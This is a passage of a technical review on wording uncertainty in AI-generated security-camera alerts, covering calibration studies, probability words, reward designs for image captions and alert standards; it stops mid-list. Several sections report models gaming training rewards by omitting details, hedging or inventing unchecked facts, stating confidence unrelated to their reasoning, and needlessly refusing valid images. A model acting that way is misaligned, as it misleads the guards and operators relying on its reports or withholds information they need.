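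*VL-Calibration* (2026) has a vision-language model state separate confidences for what it saw (v) and for its reasoning (r), then combines them as 2vr ÷ (v + r). A model that is 30% sure of the object and 90% sure of its reasoning gets an overall confidence of 45%, below the ordinary average of 60%. The method seems well suited to alerts, where the doubt is usually about the object.

But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on what the stated numbers represent. It altered parts of the text that such a model had written before stating its confidence, and checked whether the confidence changed. The model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 70% to 79% of cases, compared with 64% to 73% for the untrained model. A trained model could therefore describe a blurred object and then report a confidence that has little to do with the description.

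### What people understand by "possible" and "likely"

Some earlier research judged a text by its effect on the reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defined a text as calibrated if it let its reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions, and used proper scoring rules to train models towards that goal. More recent methods usually estimate how sure a text sounds instead of measuring what its reader would predict. This is simpler, but it works only if readers interpret the words in roughly the same way.

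People can understand the same expression of uncertainty very differently, as American intelligence officials learned in 1951. An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked how likely that was, Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, said about 65%. The official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had in mind figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

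Kent responded with a table that set "probable" at 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6. It gave no number for "possible", which Kent wanted to reserve for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues objected that fixed meanings gave language a false precision, and the table never became a general rule. Wark surveyed intelligence readers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

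"Possible" is still the most problematic word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of the expressions meant, but not on "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If only one alert in 100 is right, even a cautious template that reports a "possible handgun" could make a handgun seem about 40 times as likely as it is.

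The same paper cites experiments in which people read a probability word as a higher number when the event was common or its consequences were severe. For a gun in a school, these effects would work against each other, since guns are rare there but extremely dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured which is stronger.

"Likely" is clearer on average, but people still interpret it very differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that users of Scottish avalanche warnings read it as anything from under 10% to 100%. Ten of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may see even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. Experts on rare dangers could use "likely" for any risk well above normal, and a gun-detection company might do the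 same without realizing it.

Official definitions of "likely" also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as a probability of 66% to 100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale, 60% to 90% for NATO and 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). In OASIS's format for emergency messages, "likely" starts at about 50%.

These differences are a problem for the training methods, many of which give each hedge a single number. For example, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares how models and people use hedges. Its human reference values are averages from several studies. One study contributed 0.70 for "likely", the midpoint of a range from 0.55 to 0.85 that covered only the middle half of its participants' answers. A model could match the reference and still mislead many readers. Yeh and colleagues' list at least records how much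 the ratings of each hedge varied.

### Adding numbers to the words

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether numbers reduce the confusion. They showed 924 people, mostly members of the public in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the writers had in mind.

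The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. One had only the words. Another put the official range in brackets after them, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A third linked to a table of the ranges, and the fourth showed the range in a box when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase.

Agreement here means the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of both. If someone answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the overlap is 10 points and the span is 19, so the agreement is 53%. Average agreement was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The table and the box helped much less. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box.

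An earlier study of climate reports found a smaller benefit. Wintle and colleagues report that when Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the IPCC with a link to its table of definitions, an average of 27% of interpretations matched the table, and people opened the link only about one time in eight. Adding the ranges in brackets raised the share of matching interpretations to 40%. The benefit may have been smaller because the IPCC's categories overlap, so a reader can't easily tell whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. Strong opinions about climate change could also have influenced the answers.

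Words may be unnecessary if a model gives a numerical range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which a numerical range, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

People who have just read a number tend to repeat it, but surprisingly many didn't. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which summarises the climate studies, people pulled their estimates towards the middle, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. For an alert that is probably false, this error would make the danger seem greater.

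Training responders to interpret the words might help, because a person usually understands a word in much the same way each time, according to the reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. But Wintle and colleagues point to weather forecasters, who learn official numbers for their phrases and still interpret them differently in different contexts.

### From factual questions to cameras

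Nearly all the training results come from questions with known answers, such as trivia, maths or school subjects. Applying these methods to camera alerts raises several problems.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and check how often its answers agree. But Ta and colleagues showed that a model can read an ambiguous image the same way every time. A model trained to match its wording to that agreement would learn to sound certain about a dark shape that could be a phone. Ta and colleagues' remedy, adding noise to the image, might help, but none of these training methods uses it.

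Rare events are also hard to learn from. If one alert in 100 is right, a model that gives every alert a confidence of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a guard decide which alerts to take seriously. A scoring rule would reward improvement only slightly. The model's average squared error is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, so even a perfect model would score only about 0.01 better. Of the invented gun detector's 1,000 or so alerts, only about 10 would be true. Reviewers' decisions on them would be enough to estimate the overall precision roughly, but not to establish whether a score of 0.92 deserves a firmer phrase than 0.62. Operators could add staged footage of people with replica guns, but they would have to correct for its unrealistic base rate.

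An operator may not need a model that can judge its own confidence for the main claim in an alert, because a program can look up a calibrated detection score in a fixed table and insert the matching phrase and number. Training the vision-language model to judge its confidence would matter more for details that only it supplies, such as clothing or walking direction. No separate detector has scored those details, so the model's own confidence may be the only number available.

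A number in brackets also makes a poor estimate more persuasive. If the detector isn't calibrated, "probable handgun (62%)" helps readers agree on a wrong figure. The number may not reach the responder either. When Gemini passed messages along a chain, percentages disappeared almost as quickly as hedges.

The readers in these experiments sat at a computer with time to think, and nobody asked them to decide anything. The results show that brackets help people recover the intended probability, but not that brackets lead to better decisions. An officer who hears "twenty per cent chance of a gun" over the radio might slow down, or might remember only that a gun was mentioned.

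## How can training keep a description within its evidence?

Hedges and percentages change how sure an alert sounds, but training can also change which claims a model makes. The easiest way for a model to avoid false claims is to say less. "Something is happening in the car park" is almost never wrong, but a guard can do very little with it. Developers who train an alert model to be accurate therefore also have to train it to include what matters.

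### Rewarding a model only for avoiding inventions

CHAIR, which measures invented objects in captions, seems like an obvious training signal because a program can calculate it without human graders. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − CHAIRi. This reward equals the caption's precision, the share of the objects it mentions that are in the photo.

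Suppose a photo contains a person, a car, a bag and a bicycle, and the model writes two captions:

- "A person is standing outside" mentions one object, correctly. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%.
- "A person with a bag stands between a car and a bench" mentions four objects, three of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 75%.

A reward based on CHAIR alone scores the first caption 1 and the second 0.75, so training makes the less useful caption more likely. Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, F1, combines precision and recall, and scores the first caption 0.40 and the second 0.75.

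| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| CHAIR only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Precision and recall combined | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With CHAIR alone, the model learned to leave out nearly four in five objects. With the combined reward, it had almost the same precision and kept nearly all of its original recall. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap of 50 percentage points in recall almost certainly isn't.

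Neither reward measures grammar, so a model could also score well by writing a bare list of objects. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those of the original model.

The combined reward shares CHAIR's limits, since it covers only objects and counts them all equally. One caption from the trained model describes a skier in a "serene and focused atmosphere", a phrase the reward did not penalize. The captions "a man carrying a rifle case" and "a man threatening a woman with a rifle case" could also earn the same reward if the woman is in the picture.

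The object lists came from human labels, which most camera operators don't have. When a detector supplied the lists instead, 22.3% of captions contained an invented object, far below the original 60.9%. But an alert company that used a detector this way would train the model on the detector's mistakes. If the detector labeled phones as guns, training would give the model a higher reward for mentioning guns.

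Asking for shorter captions is a much simpler change that also had a large effect. Before any training, about 60% of InstructBLIP's long captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with only 3% to 7% of its short ones. The researchers didn't report how much the short captions left out, but an operator should still test a request for one short sentence before paying for reinforcement learning.

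### Checking one claim at a time

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method that covers colours, counts, positions and written text as well as objects. It works as follows:

1. The model being trained writes eight descriptions of an image.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, supplies a reference description of the same image.
3. Gemini also acts as a judge. It compares each of the eight descriptions with the reference and lists concrete differences, such as the number of chairs.
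4. The judge checks each difference against the image. It can find that either description is right, that both are, or that neither is.
5. The judge grades each error. A false claim is major, a missing secondary detail is medium, and a problem of style is minor. The default weights are 1.6, 1.25 and 1.
6. A program converts the errors into a reward for reinforcement learning.

One version of the reward, called actor-only, counts only the errors of the model being trained:

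R = 1 − E ÷ (1.6 × D),

where D is the number of differences and E is the total weight of that model's errors. In an invented example, a clear daytime picture shows a man with an umbrella beside a car, and the judge finds four differences.

| Difference | Trained model's description | Judge's finding | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the man's hand | A rifle | It is an umbrella | 1.6 |
| Second person | Not mentioned | A woman is standing behind the car | 1.25 |
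| Colour of the car | Red | Correct, and the reference is wrong | 0 |
| Sign on the wall | "Staff parking" | Correct, and the reference omits it | 0 |

E is 2.85, so the reward R is 1 − 2.85 ÷ 6.4, or about 0.55. Correcting the rifle would raise the reward to 0.80, and mentioning the woman instead would raise it to 0.75. That small difference of 0.05 may be reasonable for general captions, but an alert system would need much larger weights for inventing or missing a weapon.

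The other version, called relative, also credits the model for errors in the reference. The reward is 0.5 when both descriptions have equally serious errors, as they do here if the reference's wrong colour is major and its missing sign is medium. This encourages more detail, since the model gains reward by mentioning things the reference missed. In both versions, a description with no differences from the reference gets a neutral reward, so a vague text can't earn the full reward just because the judge found nothing to compare.

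The weights control the balance between inventing and omitting. The next table gives results for the relative version on 160 test images.

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

None of these settings improved both numbers, but asking the judge for a single overall rating from 0 to 10 worked worse. False claims fell quickly, but the descriptions became shorter and missed more. On a separate object-counting test, using an overall rating without a reference lowered the score from 44.1 to 31.1, while the relative version raised it to 49.8.

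The judge checks only the differences between the two descriptions, so it misses any error they share, such as calling the umbrella a rifle. This could happen fairly often, because Gemini wrote the references, judged the results and wrote the captions that the trained model first learned from. In the final evaluation, three human experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's judgements and agreed with 87% of them.

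### A penalty for "possibly"

A model can also protect its reward by hedging. "The car is red or orange" is hard to mark as false, even when the picture plainly shows a red car. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats such hedging as reward gaming and has two defences against it.

The first is in the judge's instructions. The judge must count a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, but may accept the hedge if the image is "genuinely ambiguous".

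The second defence doesn't use the image at all. A program searches the description for a fixed list of expressions, including "possibly", "probably", "appears", "might be", "hard to tell" and some phrases of the form "A or B". It then applies

new reward = old reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges).

The model can hedge once per 90 words without penalty, which allows one to three hedges in a typical description. Each extra hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%.

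The penalty roughly halved the number of hedges, from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. False claims fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per image, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The model's descriptions became much less tentative but hardly more accurate. The paper doesn't report how many of the removed hedges were about something that was unclear.

For a collection of mostly clear pictures, such a penalty makes sense. Its effect on dark or distant security footage is a matter of inference, because the paper didn't test it there. A 20-word alert would have no free hedges. Suppose the model writes two texts about a dark shape that could be a phone or a gun:

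- "A man is holding a handgun near the east entrance."
- "A man is holding what appears to be a handgun, or possibly a phone, near the east entrance."

The judge is told not to mark down the second text for hedging, but it isn't told to mark down the first for being too sure. If both start with a reward of 0.9, the two listed words "appears" and "possibly" reduce the second text's reward to about 0.74. Training would then make the firm text more likely, although the image doesn't justify its certainty. The paper's evaluation might also miss the problem, because it doesn't count a claim as false when the judge can't settle it from the image.

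The model might instead learn to write "a dark object", which isn't on the list of hedges and is hard to get wrong. So the penalty on hedging could make alerts either firmer or vaguer, and an operator would have to test which. It would also work against training that matches a model's wording to its confidence. One possible solution is to penalize hedges only about details the judge considers clear, and to penalize firm claims about the rest.

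### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

Rewarding a model for coverage alone leads it to invent details. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method that rewarded captions for helping another model answer questions about the image. Late in training, the reward kept rising while correctness fell. The captioning model was adding details that none of the questions covered, so it was not penalized for inventing them.

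Tang and colleagues therefore use two rewards:

- **Completeness.** Four vision-language models write questions about each image, about ten in total. A judge model that has only the caption tries to answer a sample of them, and the reward is the share it gets right.
- **Correctness.** A program splits the caption into as many as five claims. A judge model that has the image rates how well it supports each claim, from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average.

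The total is

R = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness.

The paper sets α to 0.05. Under its formula, a caption that answers three of five questions and has an average claim rating of 0.9 scores 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.89, of which completeness contributes only 0.03. The paper's reason for the low weight is that hallucinations are rare. That would make more sense if the 0.05 applied to correctness, so the actual weighting is unclear.

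The table shows the results for images containing text. Both columns are scores out of 100.

| Reward used | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness again made the captions less complete. Oddly, rewarding only completeness also made them less complete here, although it raised completeness on a set of charts from 71.0 to 74.6. The combined method mainly taught the model to describe more without inventing more. Across all the test sets, it raised average completeness from 50.1 to 52.8 but correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6.

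This method checks claims directly against the image, so unlike ClaimDiff-RL, it can catch an error that would also appear in a reference description. But the researchers used Qwen3-VL-2B to judge correctness, and that was also the model they were training. If it mistakes an umbrella for a rifle when writing a description, it may well approve the same claim when judging. The method also has no severity weights, so a description with four correct details and one invented gun still gets a correctness score of 0.8.

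### Learning to decline

All of these rewards assume that the model has received the right picture. For blank and mismatched pictures, Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline. They showed each training question with four different images and gave the model a target response for each:

- the right image, with the normal answer
- a blank image, with a statement that the image is blank
- a wrong image from the same subject area, with a statement that it doesn't show what the question asks about
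- a wrong image from a different subject area, with the same statement.

Before this stage, they trained the component that connects the vision encoder to the language model to match questions with their images. They tested the full method in 15 training runs on ten models. The share of blank and wrong images that the models answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

The table gives the averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

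| Image | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different subject area | Answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same subject area | Answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needlessly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, needless refusals. In individual runs, this model declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of the right images. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined for 44.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Runs with fewer unfounded answers tended to have more needless refusals.

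Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often alerts come with a blank or wrong image. Suppose one alert in 1,000 does, with the three kinds equally common. At the average rates above, this training would prevent about 36 descriptions of the wrong thing in 100,000 alerts and add about 12,200 needless refusals. That may be acceptable if the guard still gets a fixed template and the picture after a refusal, but not if the guard gets no alert.

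Operators can adjust the balance between needless refusals and unfounded answers after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which reduced one model's needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its unfounded answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, putting a separate filter in front of the original model achieved similar rates of error and refusal, but the filtered system answered only 38% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45% for the trained model and 55% for the original model without the filter.

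Training on right images alone raised the rate of unfounded answers from 45% to 96%, so a company that adapts a model to its own cameras using only well-matched examples could make the problem much worse. Adding blank images fixed the problem for blank images but not for wrong ones. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help either, and left the rate at 77%. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

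The trained model also declined more often as the researchers blurred valid images, with its refusal rate rising from 29% to 63%. Some of those refusals were probably sensible. But a blurred frame can still clearly show that a person is there and has something in one hand, and a model that declines altogether leaves that information out.

### Backing off to a less specific label

Between a firm "handgun" and a refusal, there are descriptions that are less specific but better supported. In an invented example, a system has these confidences for one frame:

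| Description | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Object in hand | 0.98 |
| Dark elongated object | 0.92 |
| Handgun | 0.15 |

If the system chooses the most specific description that meets a required confidence of 0.9, the alert reads "dark elongated object". At 0.95 it reads "object in hand", and at 0.99 it omits the object.

The numbers don't have to add up to 1, because the descriptions overlap. The 0.92 includes the 0.15 for a handgun, plus 0.77 for umbrellas, torches and other dark, elongated objects. By the conjunction rule, a general description is never less probable than a specific one it includes, but the designer has to make sure that each description includes the next. A silver handgun, for example, wouldn't count as a dark object.

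This rule keeps the text accurate, but it can hide the reason for the alert. A 15% chance of a gun is far above the usual rate in a school car park, but a guard who reads only "dark elongated object" would not know about it. The rule therefore suits details such as clothing better than it suits the main danger, whose probability the system may need to report separately.

In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, introduced a more elaborate version for image classifiers. They arranged the labels in a tree, so that a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the top, an "entity". The top label is always right and never informative. Their program calculates the probability of each general label by adding up the probabilities of the specific ones below it. It then picks the label with the highest value of

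(r + λ) × p,

where p is the label's probability, r is a reward for being specific, and λ controls caution. The program tries different values of λ on a separate set of images until the classifier reaches the required average accuracy.

Suppose the rewards in the car-park example are 1 for "object in hand", 3 for "dark elongated object" and 6 for "handgun". With λ at 0, the three values are 0.98, 2.76 and 0.90, so the program picks "dark elongated object". If λ is above about 30, it picks "object in hand".

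Deng and colleagues reported large improvements over simpler methods on sets of 65 to more than 10,000 categories. For alerts, though, the simple rule has an advantage because it applies the required confidence to every image, while the 2012 method guarantees accuracy only on average. The 2012 method also lets the operator choose the rewards. If an operator raised the reward for "handgun" to 20 because guns matter so much, its value would be 20 × 0.15 = 3.0 with λ at 0. The program would then report a handgun that is probably not there, as long as enough easy images kept the average accuracy high.

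*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) applies the same idea to classifiers that can decline to label an image. If the classifier is sure that an image shows a dog but unsure of the breed, it can answer "dog", whereas an ordinary classifier of this kind would give no answer.

### Backing off in whole sentences

Language models don't have a ready-made tree of labels, so in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write its own alternatives. The model first splits its text into separate claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below the required confidence, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. The model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

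To measure how much information a text keeps, they calculate

I = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of things of that kind).

One database lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Based on these counts, "born in London" has an information value of about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. If a model has low confidence that someone was born in London, replacing the claim with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

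The experiments tested five language models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. Each method was scored by its average error rate across different amounts of retained information. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, backing off lowered this error rate by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the questions. Compared with asking the model to revise each doubtful claim, it lowered the rate by 7% and 8%.

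This method edits a text after the model has written it, which takes extra time. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) also rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones, and shows that a model can be trained to match its level of detail to its confidence as it writes. Its tests used short factual questions and, like the work of Goren and colleagues, involved only text.

For camera alerts, the main obstacle is the confidence score. Goren and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence worked better than its word probabilities, while Ferdous found the reverse for moderately dark photos. Goren and colleagues also point out that backing off to a less specific word may not help when a model is confident and wrong. If the model reads a dark phone as a handgun every time and reports a confidence of 0.95, the back-off rule keeps "handgun".

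## What should an alert say to the person who must act on it?

Someone has to choose how firmly to phrase an alert, however well the model describes the scene. There is a serious case for firm wording even when the evidence is weak. If a gunman is walking towards a school, a guard who stops to think about the word "possible" loses time that could save lives. A false alarm usually does much less harm. Hedges also lengthen a message that someone may read on a phone while running, and if every alert contains "possible", guards will soon ignore the word.

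Guidance on public warnings seems to favour the same approach. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2* (2010) describes its format for emergency messages as a template based on academic research and practical experience, and says headlines should be as direct and actionable as possible. OASIS also expects people to act more readily on a warning that reaches them through several channels.

Whether to send an alert and how to describe its evidence are separate choices. A doctor may order a scan because of a 2% chance of cancer, but wouldn't tell the patient that they have cancer to make sure they attend. An alert can also be specific and still include a hedge. "Possible handgun, east car park, camera 14, check the live video now" gives a place and an instruction, and needs only the word "possible" to show that the detection is uncertain.

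The comparison with public warnings is also limited, because officials who tell a town to evacuate have usually already decided that the danger is real, while a guard who receives a gun alert has to help decide whether it is. OASIS provides a code, "Assess", for messages that recipients should evaluate, and advises against using it in public warnings.

### When is an alert worth sending?

The call-taker's cut-off of 4.8% for sending a large response to a possible burglary is one case of a general rule. Sending an alert has the lower average cost when the probability that the event is real is above

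p* = C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss)),

where C is the cost of each mistake. The ratios in this table are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| What the alert triggers | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | p* |
|---|---|---|
| A guard looks at the picture | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Armed police go to the scene | 20 times | 4.8% |

About 0.9% of the hypothetical gun detector's alerts were true, which is enough to justify asking a guard to look but not enough to send armed police. Suppose reviewers then reject 96% of the false alerts and pass all the real ones. That leaves about 40 false alerts and 9.5 true ones, raising precision to 19%. Given the assumed harms of false alarms and missed guns, sending police is now the right decision, but an alert that reads "man with a gun" would still be wrong about four times in five.

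The wording can also change how much harm a false alarm does. In Taylor's simulator, officers who had heard about a gun were more likely to shoot a man holding a phone. If firm wording tripled the average harm of a false alarm, p* for an armed response would rise from 4.8% to 13%. An operator who words alerts firmly because misses do so much harm would then have to send police less often.

The formula treats each alert on its own, but earlier alerts affect how people respond to later ones. In another invented example, a sensitive detector finds 95% of guns but raises so many false alarms that guards open only half of its alerts, so they see 47.5% of the guns. With a stricter detector that finds 80% of guns, guards open 90% of the alerts and see 72% of the guns.

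### Separate fields for danger and doubt

With the separate fields in OASIS's format, a gun alert can be "Immediate" in urgency and "Severe" in severity but only "Possible" in certainty.

The certainty codes are too coarse for this decision, though. "Possible" covers any probability up to about 50%, except those close to zero, so an alert with a 1% chance of being true can get the same code as one with a 49% chance. The illustrative threshold for armed police falls between the two, far below 49%. A sender could put the actual figure in an optional field for extra values, but that helps only if the responder's screen displays it.

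The severity codes also express some uncertainty. "Moderate" means a "possible threat to life or property", so a sender might choose it for a probable but mild threat or a deadly but doubtful one. Software can remove the separation completely by combining all three fields into one colour. A deadly but unlikely event could then look the same on screen as a minor but certain one.

Another required field shows whether a message concerns a real event, an exercise or a test. Crime apps reported training exercises in Waco and Frederick as real events. Spoken radio traffic has no such field, so the software would have had to work out from the conversation that these were exercises.

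### What "confirmed" means in an alarm score

The alarm industry's validation scores combine evidence and danger in one scale. Level 2 means better evidence than Level 1 that someone is there, while Levels 3 and 4 mean a more serious threat. Weak evidence of a deadly threat, such as a possible weapon, doesn't fit the scale well. Level 4 overstates the evidence, and Level 2 leaves out the weapon unless the operator mentions it separately.

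The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* describes Level 4 as a "confirmed threat to life". A dispatcher who reads "confirmed" could reasonably assume that a person had checked. But the 2024 draft defines confirmation by analytics as an automated finding of "a high probability that an event is occurring", and it gives no number for "high".

Under the draft, operators usually try to reach the customer before they report a Level 1, 2 or 3 alarm. A Level 4 alarm goes straight to the emergency centre. This saves time when the threat is real, but the most serious alarms then get the least checking. Analytics can also confirm that there is no threat, in which case the company makes no call. That is a risk if the software tends to label crime footage as normal, as some vision-language models do.

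Companies must audit their scores at least every 90 days, using a random sample of 50 to 200 alarms. If fewer than 80% of the levels are accurate, they must retrain staff, adjust the software or fix the cause in some other way. A level counts as accurate if it fitted the information available at the time, so an operator who gave Level 4 to a convincing picture of a toy gun would pass. This is a fair way to judge operators, but to learn how often a Level 4 alarm is true, the company would need to know what the police found.

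Weapon alerts now have their own standard, The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025). SecurityInfoWatch's *TMA to Standardize Monitoring Center Threat Detection Response* reports that work on it was authorised in early 2023 in response to the growing use of weapon detection and similar technologies. The Monitoring Association's *Public Review* describes a uniform procedure for active threats, with guidance on keeping records and monitoring the process. Uniform procedures make companies easier to compare, but they can also spread poor wording to all of them, as the fixed Level 4 message does for burglar alarms.

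### Observation and judgement

Readers of intelligence reports may also mistake a guess for a fact and act on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, sets rules for analysts' writing in a directive called *ICD 203*. It requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to consider alternatives. Under the directive, they should also state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that estimate. They should explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it.

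For the car-park detection, a note to a reviewer in this style could read:

- **Observed:** a person is holding a dark object.
- **Judgement:** it may be a handgun.
- **Alternatives:** a phone or a torch.
- **Reason for doubt:** poor light, and only one camera shows the hand.
- **What would settle it:** the live view from camera 15.

The last line is probably the most useful, because it tells the reviewer what to do about the doubt. Observation and judgement aren't always easy to separate, though. "Holding a handgun" is a judgement about a few dark pixels, even though it sounds like an observation. "Dark object" is closer to what the camera recorded, but a model still has to classify the pixels as an object.

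Readers can also confuse likelihood with confidence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that senior officials were confused when assessments put both in the same sentence, and that repeated revisions of the guidance had not clearly defined confidence levels. "Probably a gun, low confidence" would be even harder to interpret over a radio. An alert can avoid this confusion by giving one probability and stating the reason for doubt in plain words. Even then, a five-line alert suits a reviewer at a desk much better than an officer who is driving.

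### Linking words to parts of the picture

A reviewer can check an alert's claim faster if the alert marks the part of the image the claim refers to. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reports that an "old man in a white shirt" is stealing from a table. The video shows two older men in light shirts, so a guard relying on that description could go to the wrong one. The paper's format gives each person or object its own outline, with separate descriptions of its appearance and its movement.

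They added 3,445 such captions to eight video collections and tested whether models could produce them. One score compared the wording with a reference caption. Another compared the outlines:

overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline.

The table shows results for the strongest system overall, which combined the model Qwen3-VL with an object-tracking program. Both scores are out of 100.

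| Who the caption describes | Wording | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 25.9 | 37.1 |
| Victim or target | 4.7 | 8.0 |

Song and colleagues suggest that victims are harder because their reactions are subtler or hidden from view. On one set of pedestrian videos, the same system also marked an average of 9.5 uninvolved people or objects per video as part of the event. The exact scores are uncertain because a vision-language model helped write the reference captions and another model graded the wording, but captions this poor would be little use to a guard.

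If an alert's format has a slot for a "perpetrator", a model will tend to fill it, even if the person is a visitor with an umbrella. Labeling the slot "Person A" would avoid this. A model can also outline a hand perfectly but caption the phone in it as a gun. The outline makes that mistake easier to catch, but only for someone who can see the picture.

*Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) describes a system that gives the type of event, a heatmap and a written description as separate outputs. A reviewer could then question an alert if the text mentioned a gun while the heatmap highlighted a parked car. But the explanations come from models other than the detector, so the heatmap doesn't show why the detector raised the alert. The system also covers people's bodies to protect their privacy, and the researchers had to improve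 this step because the covering could hide weapons.

### When a model answers "uncertain"

Allowing a model to say that it doesn't know seems an obvious safeguard. Its value depends on what the system does with the answer.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four models about crime videos, sampled at one frame per second, using three wordings for each question. The easiest wording was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The medium one asked whether the frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" fighting. The models were supposed to answer yes or no, and the software treated "uncertain" as a reason not to raise an alert.

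People checked 5,909 of the frames and could recognise the crime in 40% of them. With the medium wording, the model LLaVA output "uncertain" for 80% of all frames. The second row below is derived from the published averages.

| Question put to LLaVA | Flagged when the crime was visible | Flagged when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Medium wording | 17.0% | 13.7% |
| Average of the other two wordings | 52.6% | 19.9% |

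The medium wording produced somewhat fewer false alerts but missed far more crimes. Its "uncertain" answers were also almost no help in telling which frames showed the crime. The published figures imply that 35% to 41% of the frames with that answer did, about the same share as in the whole sample. A system that treats "uncertain" as "no" would have discarded all of those frames without telling anyone.

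An "uncertain" result should go to a person whenever the chance of a real event is above the threshold for asking someone to look. But with a model that returns "uncertain" for four frames in five, that person would have to review most of the footage. Before adopting this rule, an operator would have to test whether the model returns "uncertain" more often when the picture is unclear.

Cavasin and colleagues treat a "yes" only as a request for a person to look. They rank the flagged frames by the model's confidence score but don't interpret that score as a probability. An alert screen should make both points clear to the reviewer. Even the most selective model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered "yes" for about 0.07% of frames in normal videos, which at one frame per second is around 60 frames a day for each camera and question. Many may belong to the same few events, but a guard with 50 cameras could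 still stop opening the alerts.

### Checking the text against its source

If a language model writes from a detector's output, a second program can compare the message with that output before anyone reads it. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested such a check on explanations of predictions about matters such as exam results, credit and strokes. It works as follows:

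1. A language model writes the explanation from a table of the four most important facts.
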